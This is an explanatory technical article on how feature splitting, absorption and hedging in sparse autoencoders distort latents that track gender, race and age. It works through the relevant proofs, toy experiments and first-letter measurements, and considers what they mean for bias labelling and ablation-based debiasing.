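# Feature Splitting and Feature Absorption in Demographic Features of Sparse Autoencoders

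## Sparse autoencoders, demographic latents, splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language or image model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a very long list. Researchers hope that each latent will match something a person can name, such as Arabic script, a famous bridge, or a text being about a woman. Some look for latents that track gender, race or age, because these would show where a model uses a demographic attribute and provide a way to turn that use off.

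Two known defects of SAEs complicate the study of demographic latents. In feature splitting, an SAE represents one concept with several narrow latents. In feature absorption, a latent that appears to represent a general concept fails to activate on some instances of it because a more specific latent activates instead. Researchers have measured absorption mostly on spelling tasks, such as identifying whether a word begins with S, and no study appears to have applied the standard measure to a demographic attribute. Much of what people can say about absorption in gender or race latents is therefore inference.

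### From activations to latents

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, the activation vector. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found that even in a model with a single layer, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and the directions overlap a little. This works as long as few of the concepts are present at once.

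A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a concept that the underlying model represents. (Many papers also use "feature" for the units of the SAE. The trouble with demographic latents lies in the mismatch between the two, so they need separate names.) Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, treat each activation vector as a weighted sum of unknown feature directions, with most of the weights at zero. The SAE has to recover those directions from the activations alone. It does so in two steps:

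f = σ(E a + b)

â = D f + c

Here a is the activation vector, E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and b and c are biases. The nonlinearity σ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f holds one number per latent, mostly zeros, and â is the reconstruction of a. Each latent i therefore has two parts. Its row of E decides when it fires, and its column of D, call it dᵢ, is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction:

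â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The two parts need not match. A latent can fire on a narrow set of cases and still add a direction with a broader meaning, as happens in absorption.

Training adjusts the matrices to make this loss small:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared term measures reconstruction error. The other term adds up the latent activations and multiplies the sum by λ, so every active latent increases the loss. Top-K SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest activations. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies this design to the text encoder of an image generator. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on an input. The total number of latents can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. No term in the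 loss refers to gender or any other human category, so an SAE learns a "female" latent only if it helps to reconstruct the activations from few active latents.

### How a latent gets its name

After training, a latent is identified only by an index number. To name it, researchers usually look for what its top-activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly, have in common. When there are tens of thousands of latents, they use a language model to read the examples and write a short description of each latent. To test the description, a model uses it to predict where the latent will fire on new text. When labelled data exist, researchers can also search for the latent whose activity most closely tracks the label.

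For *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge summaries of adults who had reported their race as White or Black/African-American through two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, and then through SAEs with about 16,000 latents. For each note, they recorded each latent's highest activation on any token. They then trained a linear probe, a supervised linear classifier, to predict the patient's race from these values. (Probes are more often trained on the model's raw activations.) In both models, the latent with the largest weight in the probe had a description about African-American ethnicity, and they treated it as "the Black latent".

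Used alone, the Black latent reached an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. AUROC is roughly the probability that a Black patient's note gets a higher value than a white patient's, and random guessing would give 0.5. Ahsan and Wallace call the correlation strong, but the latent is a rather weak classifier. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, though, so no latent could have classified them well just by detecting explicit mentions. The top examples included "Black" and "African American", but also preterm labour, cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. "Black latent" is thus a researcher's summary of varied examples, and a different reader might have summarised them differently. Descriptions also depend on the text used to produce them. For example, a latent with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired on heart valve replacements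 in clinical notes.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, rank latents by their correlation with binary demographic labels, and separately by their estimated effect on the model's answer. They take the top 100 latents per layer from each ranking, so they don't have to assume that a single latent represents gender.

### What the top examples leave out

Precision and recall measure how well a latent works as a detector. Precision is the share of its firings that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. Top-activating examples can reveal false positives, such as a recipe among twenty passages about women, but they cannot reveal the true cases a latent misses, because they include only passages on which it fired.

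In an early example, Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly, so it was precise at the activations that mattered. In a random sample, however, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the"), and a different Arabic latent was active on those instances. Bricken and colleagues could detect these misses because a computer can recognise Arabic script from its character codes, but no such check exists for whether a passage is about a woman.

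Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for silent misses on a larger scale. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how often the latent fired on those. Of 1,347 latents that scored high on interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine activating passages, so the latents were missing text they should have fired on.

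Six per cent is a small share, but Tian and colleagues had first set aside about four-fifths of their sample because those latents fired too rarely or failed on shortened versions of their own examples. We can infer little about those latents from the figure. The test can also miss cases where a latent should fire but doesn't, because the new passages imitate the ones on which it already fires. If a "female" latent never fires on "mother", its examples contain no mothers, and the imitations may contain few.

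### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a small SAE has one latent for "female" that fires on every mention of a woman. Researchers then train a larger SAE on the same model. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes.

| Word in the text | Small SAE | Larger SAE with splitting | Larger SAE with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| she, woman, aunt | "female" fires | a latent for general female words fires | "female" fires |
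| mother | "female" fires | "mother" fires | only "mother" fires |
| actress | "female" fires | "actress" fires | only "actress" fires |
| Maria, Aisha | "female" fires | a latent for female first names fires | only the first-name latent fires |

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. Their smallest SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64, which fired mostly on letters, on digits, and on strings that encode ordinary text. One with 16,384 latents had many more. They conjectured that a small SAE summarises a cluster of related features that a larger one separates.

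Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) found one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to spot, and anyone who wants all the words beginning with either can use the two latents together. They detect such splits with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only k latents. If two latents classify much better than one, the concept has probably split. In the invented example, counting a passage as female whenever any of the four parts fires recovers everything the original latent covered.

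Chanin and colleagues coined the term feature absorption for a less benign effect. It concerns hierarchical features, where a parent feature such as "female" is present whenever a child feature such as "mother" is. First names fit this pattern only loosely, since some belong to men as well. Write g for the model's "female" direction and m for whatever is specific to mothers. On the word "mother", the model's activation contains g + m. Ideally, two SAE latents would fire, one adding g and the other m. But an SAE can also give the "mother" latent the combined direction g + m and leave the "female" latent inactive. The sparsity penalty favors this solution because it reconstructs the activation equally well with one active latent instead of two. In partial absorption, the "female" latent still fires on "mother", but more weakly than it should.

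In a hypothetical set of 1,000 mentions of women, 600 use general words, 150 say "mother", 50 say "actress" and 200 are first names. If other latents absorb the last three groups, the "female" latent fires only on the 600, with perfect precision and a recall of 0.6. Recall would also be 0.6 if the feature had split and someone found only the general-words latent, so these scores alone don't distinguish absorption from splitting. The examples of a split latent look narrow, so a reader can guess that there are others. Absorption is harder to notice because the "female" latent still fires on "she", "aunt", "queen" and "waitress" and therefore seems to cover the whole concept. Adding the absorbing latents to the group could fill the gap, but they have labels such as "mother" or the name of one actress, and there may be a great many of them.

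Low recall alone does not prove absorption. The model may not have represented the woman in the passage, or the SAE may have failed to capture that representation. Chanin and colleagues therefore look for tokens on which a linear probe finds the concept in the activations but the latents for it do not fire, and then check which other latent represents it instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) dispute the strict parent-and-child account of absorption. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, they use the spelling task to argue that absorption can be an overlap between concepts the SAE itself has formed, without a hierarchy.

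### One latent per concept

Much applied work assumes that each attribute has one latent and that this latent misses few cases. Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write that latents "(ideally) correspond to" concepts, which allows that in practice they may not. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, point out that matching each attribute to its best latent assumes exactly one latent per attribute, which is false when features split. Their own method builds a group of latents for each attribute. It picks the latent that best matches the labelled cases, removes the cases that latent covers, and repeats this on the remainder until another latent no longer helps. The attribute counts as present if any latent in the group fires.

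There is a geometric reason to doubt the assumption in general. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single latent can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hulls of the two sets (the smallest regions without dents that contain them) do not meet. For "female", every mother, actress and Maria would have to fall on one side of the boundary and all other text on the other. Even where such a boundary exists, training may not find it. Their experiments with ten image classes and five review ratings gave mixed results. Among ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best score from several latents that had to fire together. Across ReLU and Top-K SAEs, 12 of the 15 did best with a single Top-K latent. A single latent is therefore sometimes enough, but this has to be checked.

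There may be no such latent for race. In a mortgage experiment described in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), steering (pushing the model's activations along a chosen direction) showed that race information affected credit decisions. But a regression of SAE latents on a Black/not-Black indicator, with controls for credit score, income, loan size and county, found no race latent at any of four layers. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also reports that information about race and ethnicity is distributed across internal features. Either heavy splitting or an SAE's failure to isolate race would produce this pattern, and neither result shows which occurred.

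Two practices rely on the assumption. One is labelling, in which a researcher runs texts through the model and the SAE and marks a text as being about a woman, or a Black patient, wherever the latent fires, perhaps above some threshold. This takes little work, because no further hand-labelling is needed once someone has chosen the latent. But the counts are only as good as the latent's recall, and absorption would concentrate the errors in certain kinds of mention. In the invented example, the count misses mothers, actresses and women mentioned by name but still includes uses of "she", so any comparison between groups or topics would be skewed in the same way.

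The other practice is debiasing by ablation. Ablating a latent means setting its activation to zero, which removes fᵢdᵢ from the reconstruction, and observing what changes in the output. Ahsan and Wallace zero the Black latent while the model writes descriptions of imaginary patients. Gadgil and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, use biographies labeled by profession and gender. They find the gender latents, zero them, and train a profession classifier on what remains. Absorption can make this fail. On the word "mother", the "female" latent is already at zero, so zeroing it changes nothing, and the direction g still reaches the rest of the model through the "mother" latent.

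All of these judgements depend on coarse labels. Shan and Mueller use two genders and four racial categories, attach them to lists of first names, and describe the categories as "textual proxies" for demographic information. Ahsan and Wallace keep two self-reported groups because the others were too small. In work on images, the label often records how a person looks to an annotator. First names and appearance correlate with a demographic attribute but don't determine it, so when a latent's activations don't match a label based on them, the label may be wrong.

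## Proofs and toy models: why a general latent stops firing

Chanin and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two features, that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. They also train tiny SAEs on artificial data with known true features to see whether training leads to absorption. This section calls the parent feature "female" and the child feature "mother", but these are only labels, since neither the proof nor the experiments involve gender.

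### The proof for two features

Let f₁ be the direction for "female" and f₂ the direction for what is specific to mothers (the g and m of the earlier example). Both have length 1 and they are orthogonal (at right angles), so f₁·f₁ = f₂·f₂ = 1 and f₁·f₂ = 0. The child feature f₂ never occurs without the parent feature f₁, so an activation is f₁ (a woman, with no mention of motherhood) with probability p₁₀, f₁ + f₂ (a mother) with probability p₁₁, and zero otherwise.

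The SAE has one latent per feature and no biases. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has taken over.

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| "female" | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| "mother" | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0 each latent has its own feature and nothing else. At δ = 1 absorption is complete.

A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder row with the input, passed through the ReLU. On a woman who is not a mother, the input is f₁:

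"female" latent: (f₁ − δf₂)·f₁ = 1

"mother" latent: f₂·f₁ = 0

reconstruction: 1 × f₁ = f₁

On a mother, the input is f₁ + f₂:

"female" latent: (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ

"mother" latent: f₂·(f₁ + f₂) = 1

reconstruction: (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The δ terms cancel because the "mother" latent adds whatever the "female" latent stops contributing. The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, so the reconstruction error does not push training toward any particular value.

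The sparsity penalty does give a reason. The activations add up to 1 in the first case and to 2 − δ in the second, so the expected sparsity cost is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Suppose a quarter of all inputs involve a woman and a fifth of those involve a mother, so that p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. The sparsity penalty is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

The reduction in the penalty equals p₁₁, so a common child feature gives a stronger incentive for absorption than a rare one. Because the penalty sums activations, it also falls steadily as δ rises, so training can move towards full absorption in small steps. If the penalty were instead a fixed amount for each active latent, a mother would activate two latents at every δ below 1, and only full absorption would reduce the penalty.

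Many SAEs keep every decoder column at length 1, since otherwise they could shrink their activations, lengthen the columns and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. The "mother" column in the proof breaks that rule, because its length is √(1 + δ²). *A is for Absorption* does not work through the unit-length case, but the same steps apply. Scaling the column down to length 1 forces the "mother" latent to fire at √(1 + δ²) to reach the same reconstruction, and the expected cost becomes

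p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

| δ | Cost with the proof's columns | Cost with unit-length columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

The reduction in loss shrinks from 0.050 to about 0.029, but the loss still falls throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the incentive to increase δ is weaker but remains.

### Training small SAEs on artificial data

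The proof only compares SAEs that already have these weights. It doesn't show that training would produce them, a condition that Chanin and colleagues state in their conclusion and test in toy experiments. The experiments use four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space, each either absent or present at strength 1. Feature 0 occurs in 25% of inputs, and the other three occur in 5% each. Each input is the sum of the features that occur in it, and the researchers train an SAE with four latents on 100 million inputs.

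When the four features occur independently, the SAE recovers all of them perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then make one change, letting feature 1 occur only when feature 0 does, still in 5% of inputs overall. The two features now have the same frequencies as "female" and "mother" in the earlier example. After this change, the latent for feature 0 fires only when feature 1 is absent, and the latent for feature 1 adds both directions. The other two latents remain perfect. Since every feature is as common as before, the dependence between features 0 and 1 must cause the failure.

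"Female" has many child features. *Feature Hedging* by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) includes a toy model in which a parent has three children, each present in 15% of the parent's cases, and a standard SAE cuts all three out of the parent's encoder. Multiple children can cause double-counting, which the two-feature proof leaves out. If the latents for "Maria" and "mother" both carry the "female" direction and both fire, the reconstruction contains that direction twice. In the toy model, two or more children would coincide in only about 6% of the parent's cases if they occur independently, and this overlap didn't prevent absorption. A detailed description of a woman might activate many children together, which should make full absorption less advantageous.

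Top-K SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption can still help them stay within their limit on active latents. Chanin and colleagues train a BatchTopK SAE, which may use an average of k latents per input, on twelve features with k = 2. The parent occurs in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and ten independent features in 15% of inputs each. An average input therefore contains 2.14 features, slightly more than the SAE can represent separately. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the SAE needs only 1.9 latents on average, which is within the limit. The trained SAE shows clear absorption. With k = 3, however, there would be no such shortage of latents on average.

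Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a different explanation. They show that hierarchies of concepts produce absorption at partial minima, which are points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Training could get stuck at these points, so absorption could be common even if another solution has a lower loss. However, their analysis uses an approximation for very rare features, each occurring in at most 1 in n inputs, where n is the total number of features. "Female" is far more common than that in ordinary text.

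### When the parent fires weakly

Features in a real model vary in strength from one context to the next. To imitate this, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent vary around 1 while the child stays fixed. The result is partial absorption:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
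| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent adds both directions in a fixed proportion, so it alone cannot reproduce a parent whose strength changes. The parent's latent supplies the rest. The numbers match the unit-length version of the proof at δ ≈ 0.78. The child's latent should then fire at √(1 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27, and the parent's at 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 for a parent strength of 1.00, or 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 for a strength of 0.90. At a strength of 0.75 the subtraction gives a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero.

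If a "female" latent behaved this way, it would fire at about a fifth of its normal strength on a clear mention of a mother and not at all on a faint one. Whether the weak firing counts as a miss depends on the researcher's threshold. *A Geometric View* (Zhang et al.) defines absorption as the parent's unit failing to activate on part of the child concept, so the activation of 0.22 on the clear mention would not count.

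### "Mother" and "nurse"

Being a mother implies being female, whereas being a nurse only correlates with it. Work on bias deals much more often with correlations, such as those between a group and certain occupations, hobbies or writing styles. Chanin and colleagues test this weaker relation by letting the child occur with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both occur, the parent's latent fires at 0.67 instead of 1.00, and the child's at 1.05. This is a milder form of partial absorption, and a detector with a low threshold would still catch all of these cases.

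In the same experiment, the child's latent fires at 0.95 when the child occurs without the parent. If the latent's decoder column has unit length, as these values suggest, it adds about 0.30 of the parent's direction to an input that contains none of it. If the child were "nurse" and the parent "female", the SAE would reconstruct a male nurse as slightly female.

One can extend the proof to see why strict implication makes such a difference (this step, too, is absent from *A is for Absorption*). Let p₀₁ be the probability that the child occurs without the parent. On those inputs the child's latent wrongly adds δf₁, which produces a squared error of δ². The part of the loss that depends on δ is then

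p₀₁δ² − λp₁₁δ

and it is smallest at

δ = λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁)

or at δ = 1 if this value exceeds 1. For "mother", p₀₁ is zero and any penalty at all favours full absorption. For "nurse", the answer depends on the penalty and on how lopsided the occupation is. With λ = 0.05, a ratio of 19 women to 1 man gives δ ≈ 0.48, and a ratio of 3 to 1 gives δ ≈ 0.08. The formula covers only SAEs with weights of the proof's form, so it is a guide to the direction of the effect and not to its size in a trained SAE.

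These calculations depend on how often two features occur together inside the model, not on what the features mean. If every nurse in the training text were a woman, and the model represented each of them as one, "nurse" would behave exactly like "mother". The phrase "the mother of all battles" weakens the implication from "mother" to "female" if the model represents no woman there. How often the features occur together in the model may differ from how often they do in the text. A model that treats nurses as female by default would represent "nurse" and "female" together more often than they occur together in its training data.

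For the same reason, researchers can't identify parents and children just by checking which latents fire together. A common rule is that a parent must fire whenever its child does. *Tree SAE* (2026) shows that this rule tends to make very frequent latents the parents of many others, and describes the rule as necessary but insufficient. The rule would also reject true pairs under absorption, because a "mother" latent that has fully absorbed "female" never fires together with the "female" latent.

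### Hedging: when there are too few latents

In all of these toy models, the SAE has as many latents as there are features, but a real model probably has far more features than any SAE has latents. As a result, an SAE can have a latent for one of two related features but none for the other. It then mixes some of the missing feature into the latent it has, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging.

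They demonstrate it with a single latent and two features. In the hierarchical version, the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in a fifth of those, again matching the "female" and "mother" example. The latent's encoder and decoder both point mostly along the parent's direction, with a child component about a quarter as large. Such a "female" latent would fire roughly a quarter more strongly on "mother" than on "woman", whereas absorption would make it fire less on "mother".

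The cause is also different. With only one latent, the SAE gets a lower squared error by reconstructing both kinds of input imperfectly than by reconstructing one perfectly. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help in the hierarchical case, because the child feature occurs only when the latent is already firing, so mixing it in never activates the latent on additional inputs.

Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging. When the second feature occurs in 20% of the first feature's cases and 10% of all others, the latent mixes them under a weak sparsity penalty but not a strong one. When Chanin and colleagues reverse the two percentages, so that the features tend to avoid each other, the latent contains a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty does not change this. By analogy, an "engineer" latent in a narrow SAE could have a little of "female" subtracted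 from it, though nobody has demonstrated this.

An SAE with two latents recovers both features correctly in either of these correlated setups. The 95% experiment showed partial absorption, but the correlation here is much weaker, with the first feature present in only 40% of the cases where the second occurs. Absorption begins somewhere between 40% and 95%, depending on the penalty. Many gendered occupations fall within that range, and we can't tell from these experiments how an SAE would treat them.

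Chanin and colleagues also measure hedging in SAEs trained on real language models. They add 64 new latents to an SAE, continue training, and check how far the old decoder columns move along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. If an old latent had hedged, its decoder column should lose the component that now has its own latent. Absorption would not produce this movement, because it leaves the parent's decoder column unchanged. In one case, an older latent for the HTML attribute that links to CSS stylesheets lost its stylesheet component to a new latent for stylesheets.

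On the smaller Gemma 2 model, they tested SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents. All of them showed some hedging, and it was far worse in those with 4,096 latents or fewer. The SAEs in which Ahsan and Wallace found their "Black latent" have widths within the tested range, so that latent may well contain parts of other concepts that correlate with race. Training a wider SAE would reduce this contamination but also add more specific latents that could absorb the general one.

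### A different use of the word "absorption"

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the point at which absorption becomes worthwhile. In that paper, absorption means that the SAE represents all the child features by the direction they share, instead of representing each one separately. The formula therefore concerns a different outcome from a general "female" latent that stops firing.

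The setup has a parent direction v of length 1 and child directions uᵢ = v + αrᵢ. The rᵢ are what distinguishes one child from another. They have length 1 and are orthogonal to v and to each other, and α sets how large the differences are. Each child occurs independently with the same probability. If k children occur together, the activation is their sum, which is kv plus α times the sum of their rᵢ. The penalty is a fixed price λ for every active latent. *HiPACE* compares two strategies:

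- **One latent per child:** k latents fire and the reconstruction is exact, for a total cost of λk.
- **One latent for the parent:** a single latent fires with strength k and the differences between the children are lost. The error is α²k, for a total cost of α²k + λ.

The second strategy is at least as cheap when λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k. For two or more active children, the boundary is therefore

λc = α²k / (k − 1)

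With α² = 0.25, the boundary is 0.50 for two active children and about 0.31 for five, and it approaches 0.25 as their number grows, so the shared direction becomes worthwhile sooner when many similar children occur at once. With one active child, the shared direction is never worthwhile, because both strategies use one latent and the shared direction is not exact.

A latent with direction v + αrᵢ is a child latent that carries the parent's direction, which is what full absorption looks like in the earlier proof. So the alternative that *HiPACE* treats as unabsorbed closely resembles what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. The parent also never occurs alone in this setup, so nothing in it corresponds to a "female" latent that fires on "woman" but not on "mother". *HiPACE* separates three meanings of "absorption" in an appendix and acknowledges that its theorem doesn't predict the kind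 that Chanin and colleagues measure.

| Effect | What happens on "mother" | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption in Chanin and colleagues | The "female" latent is silent or weak, and the "mother" latent adds its direction | Strict or nearly strict implication, pressure for sparsity, wide SAEs |
| Hedging | The "female" latent fires too strongly, and there is no "mother" latent | Any correlation, too few latents |
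| Absorption in *HiPACE* | The "female" latent fires, and the detail about motherhood is lost | A high price per latent, several similar children at once |

The evidence for the formula is mixed. The formula's predictions matched all 30 synthetic settings to within 15%, but that test compared the same two strategies on random samples, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Top-K SAEs trained on such data came close to the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's differences, a mixture that the theorem leaves out.

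On a small real language model, Pythia-160m, the first test gave a correlation of +0.41, but the preregistered prediction required −0.6 or lower. Zhang and colleagues then developed another measure, based on how well decoder directions match a family of nouns compared with its members. They chose this measure before testing new families and obtained correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers. This is respectable evidence that SAEs reflect some semantic hierarchy, although the measure was developed after the first prediction had failed. *HiPACE* also dismisses hedging as an explanation because encoder and decoder directions agree closely, with a median cosine of 0.94, but this agreement cannot rule out hedging, which alters both directions in the same way.

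### How well demographic attributes fit the models

All these models assume that a feature is a single direction and that the activation is a sum of such directions. This is plausible for gender in many contexts, though "nurse" only suggests a gender while "she" specifies one. It's less clear for race, since the mortgage experiment mentioned earlier found no race latent. If a model has no single direction for race, there is no f₁ for another latent to absorb, and the proof doesn't apply.

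The proof still works if the directions for "female" and "mother" overlap, as they probably do. As long as they don't coincide, an SAE can choose encoder rows that each respond to only one of the two. With unit-length columns and a cosine of c between the directions, the "mother" latent fires at √(2 + 2c) under full absorption. For c = 0.5, absorption lowers the expected sparsity penalty in the running example from 0.300 to about 0.287. This reduction is less than half of the one for orthogonal directions, but it still favors absorption. The calculation doesn't account for crowding in a real model, where thousands of overlapping features make exact separation impossible.

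A larger gap between toy models and real ones is that someone who builds a toy model knows its true features. Tang and colleagues constructed synthetic data with known features and found that SAEs could bring the reconstruction error close to zero without recovering any of the true directions. Researchers can detect this failure in a toy model by comparing the latents with the features used to generate the data. For gender or race, they have only labels and probes to compare the latents with.

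Strict implication also fits some attributes much better than others. Many English words imply a gender, such as "mother", "widow", "nun" and "queen", and some imply an age, such as "toddler" and "octogenarian". Few everyday words strictly imply that someone is Black, and surnames, dialect and neighbourhoods only correlate with race, often weakly. If the toy models carry over, it should mainly be gender and age latents that stop firing entirely on specific words, while race latents should more often be weakened by partial absorption or contaminated by hedging, but this has not yet been tested.

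## Measuring absorption in language models: the first-letter experiments

Toy SAEs show absorption when researchers plant the features. To look for it in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a general feature that was indisputably present or absent on any token. They chose a word's first letter because a short program can label a model's whole vocabulary this way without error. The first letter is also like the parent feature in the proof, since "short" implies "starts with S" just as "mother" implies "female".

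An SAE can only miss a feature that the model represents, so Chanin and colleagues checked that their main model, Gemma-2-2B (the version of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters), could name a token's first letter. It did this well for tokens of every length, although it got worse at spelling whole tokens as they got longer.

### Comparing latents with probes

Each prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues record the residual stream, the running sum of activations that every layer reads and adds to, at the token "dog". They use these vectors to train one linear probe per letter, with 80% of the tokens for training and 20% for evaluation. They also feed the vectors to the SAEs, which come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection and have about 16,000 or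 65,000 latents.

The latent selected for each letter is the one whose encoder row has the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent stands out, or at most a few do. Using a k-sparse probe to select the best single latent gives almost the same results.

No SAE matched the probes on F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best L0 differed between letters, and rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0. If demographic features behave similarly, an SAE with a good "female" latent could still have a poor "elderly" latent.

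Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by setting the true letter's latent to zero and turning on the latent for a different letter chosen at random. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the edit worked fairly well on average, but it succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, though the experiment did not test whether it was the cause.

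### The word "short"

In one layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of these words but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead. Its top examples are variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so a researcher would label it "short" and have no reason to connect it with spelling.

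The decoder column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly. The amount that a latent adds along the probe direction is its activation times this cosine (for a decoder column of length 1), so the two factors cancel:

latent 6510 on a typical S word: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

latent 1085 on "short": 5 × 0.12 = 0.6

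The activations here are relative to latent 6510's, so the "short" latent supplies about as much of the S direction as the main latent normally would. A search for latents that closely resemble the probe could easily overlook the "short" latent, since its similarity of 0.12 looks negligible.

To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablate the latents one at a time and observe the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. Their measure is the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25:

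m = logit(correct letter) − mean logit(incorrect letters)

The experiments add the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the SAE does not change the model's behaviour. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6 on m, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5.

The latent presumably carries other information about "short", and some of it might also have helped the model answer. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect, which is strong evidence that the model used the S direction inside the "short" latent to name the letter.

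### How they count splits and absorption

Before counting absorption, Chanin and colleagues separate it from ordinary splitting. They train a linear probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, rank the latents by weight, and then train k-sparse probes on the top k, for k from 1 to 15. If increasing k by one raises F1 by more than 0.03, they treat the added latent as part of a split. For the letter L, which has separate latents for lowercase and uppercase, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

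The latents that pass this test are the main latents for the letter. The procedure for absorption then has four steps:

1. Find the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take a random sample of 200 and estimate from that.
2. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens, using integrated gradients, a method that approximates ablation without rerunning the model for every latent.
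3. Take the latent whose ablation lowers m the most. Check that its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and that its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up.
4. If both conditions hold, count the token as absorbed.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of true positives of the linear probe.

Suppose the probe correctly finds 950 words that start with S, the main latents do not activate on 150 of them, and 60 of those pass step 3. The absorption rate is 60/950, or 6.3%, although the main latents missed 15.8% of the words. The other 90 words might involve several absorbing latents at once, or the SAE might have failed to reconstruct the letter at all. Researchers therefore also need a latent's recall to know how many cases it misses.

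Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. Most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so the cutoff of 0.025 mainly removes irrelevant latents before the compute-intensive ablation step. They say any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well as 1.0. Using the highest of the incorrect letters in m instead of their average gave nearly the same curve.

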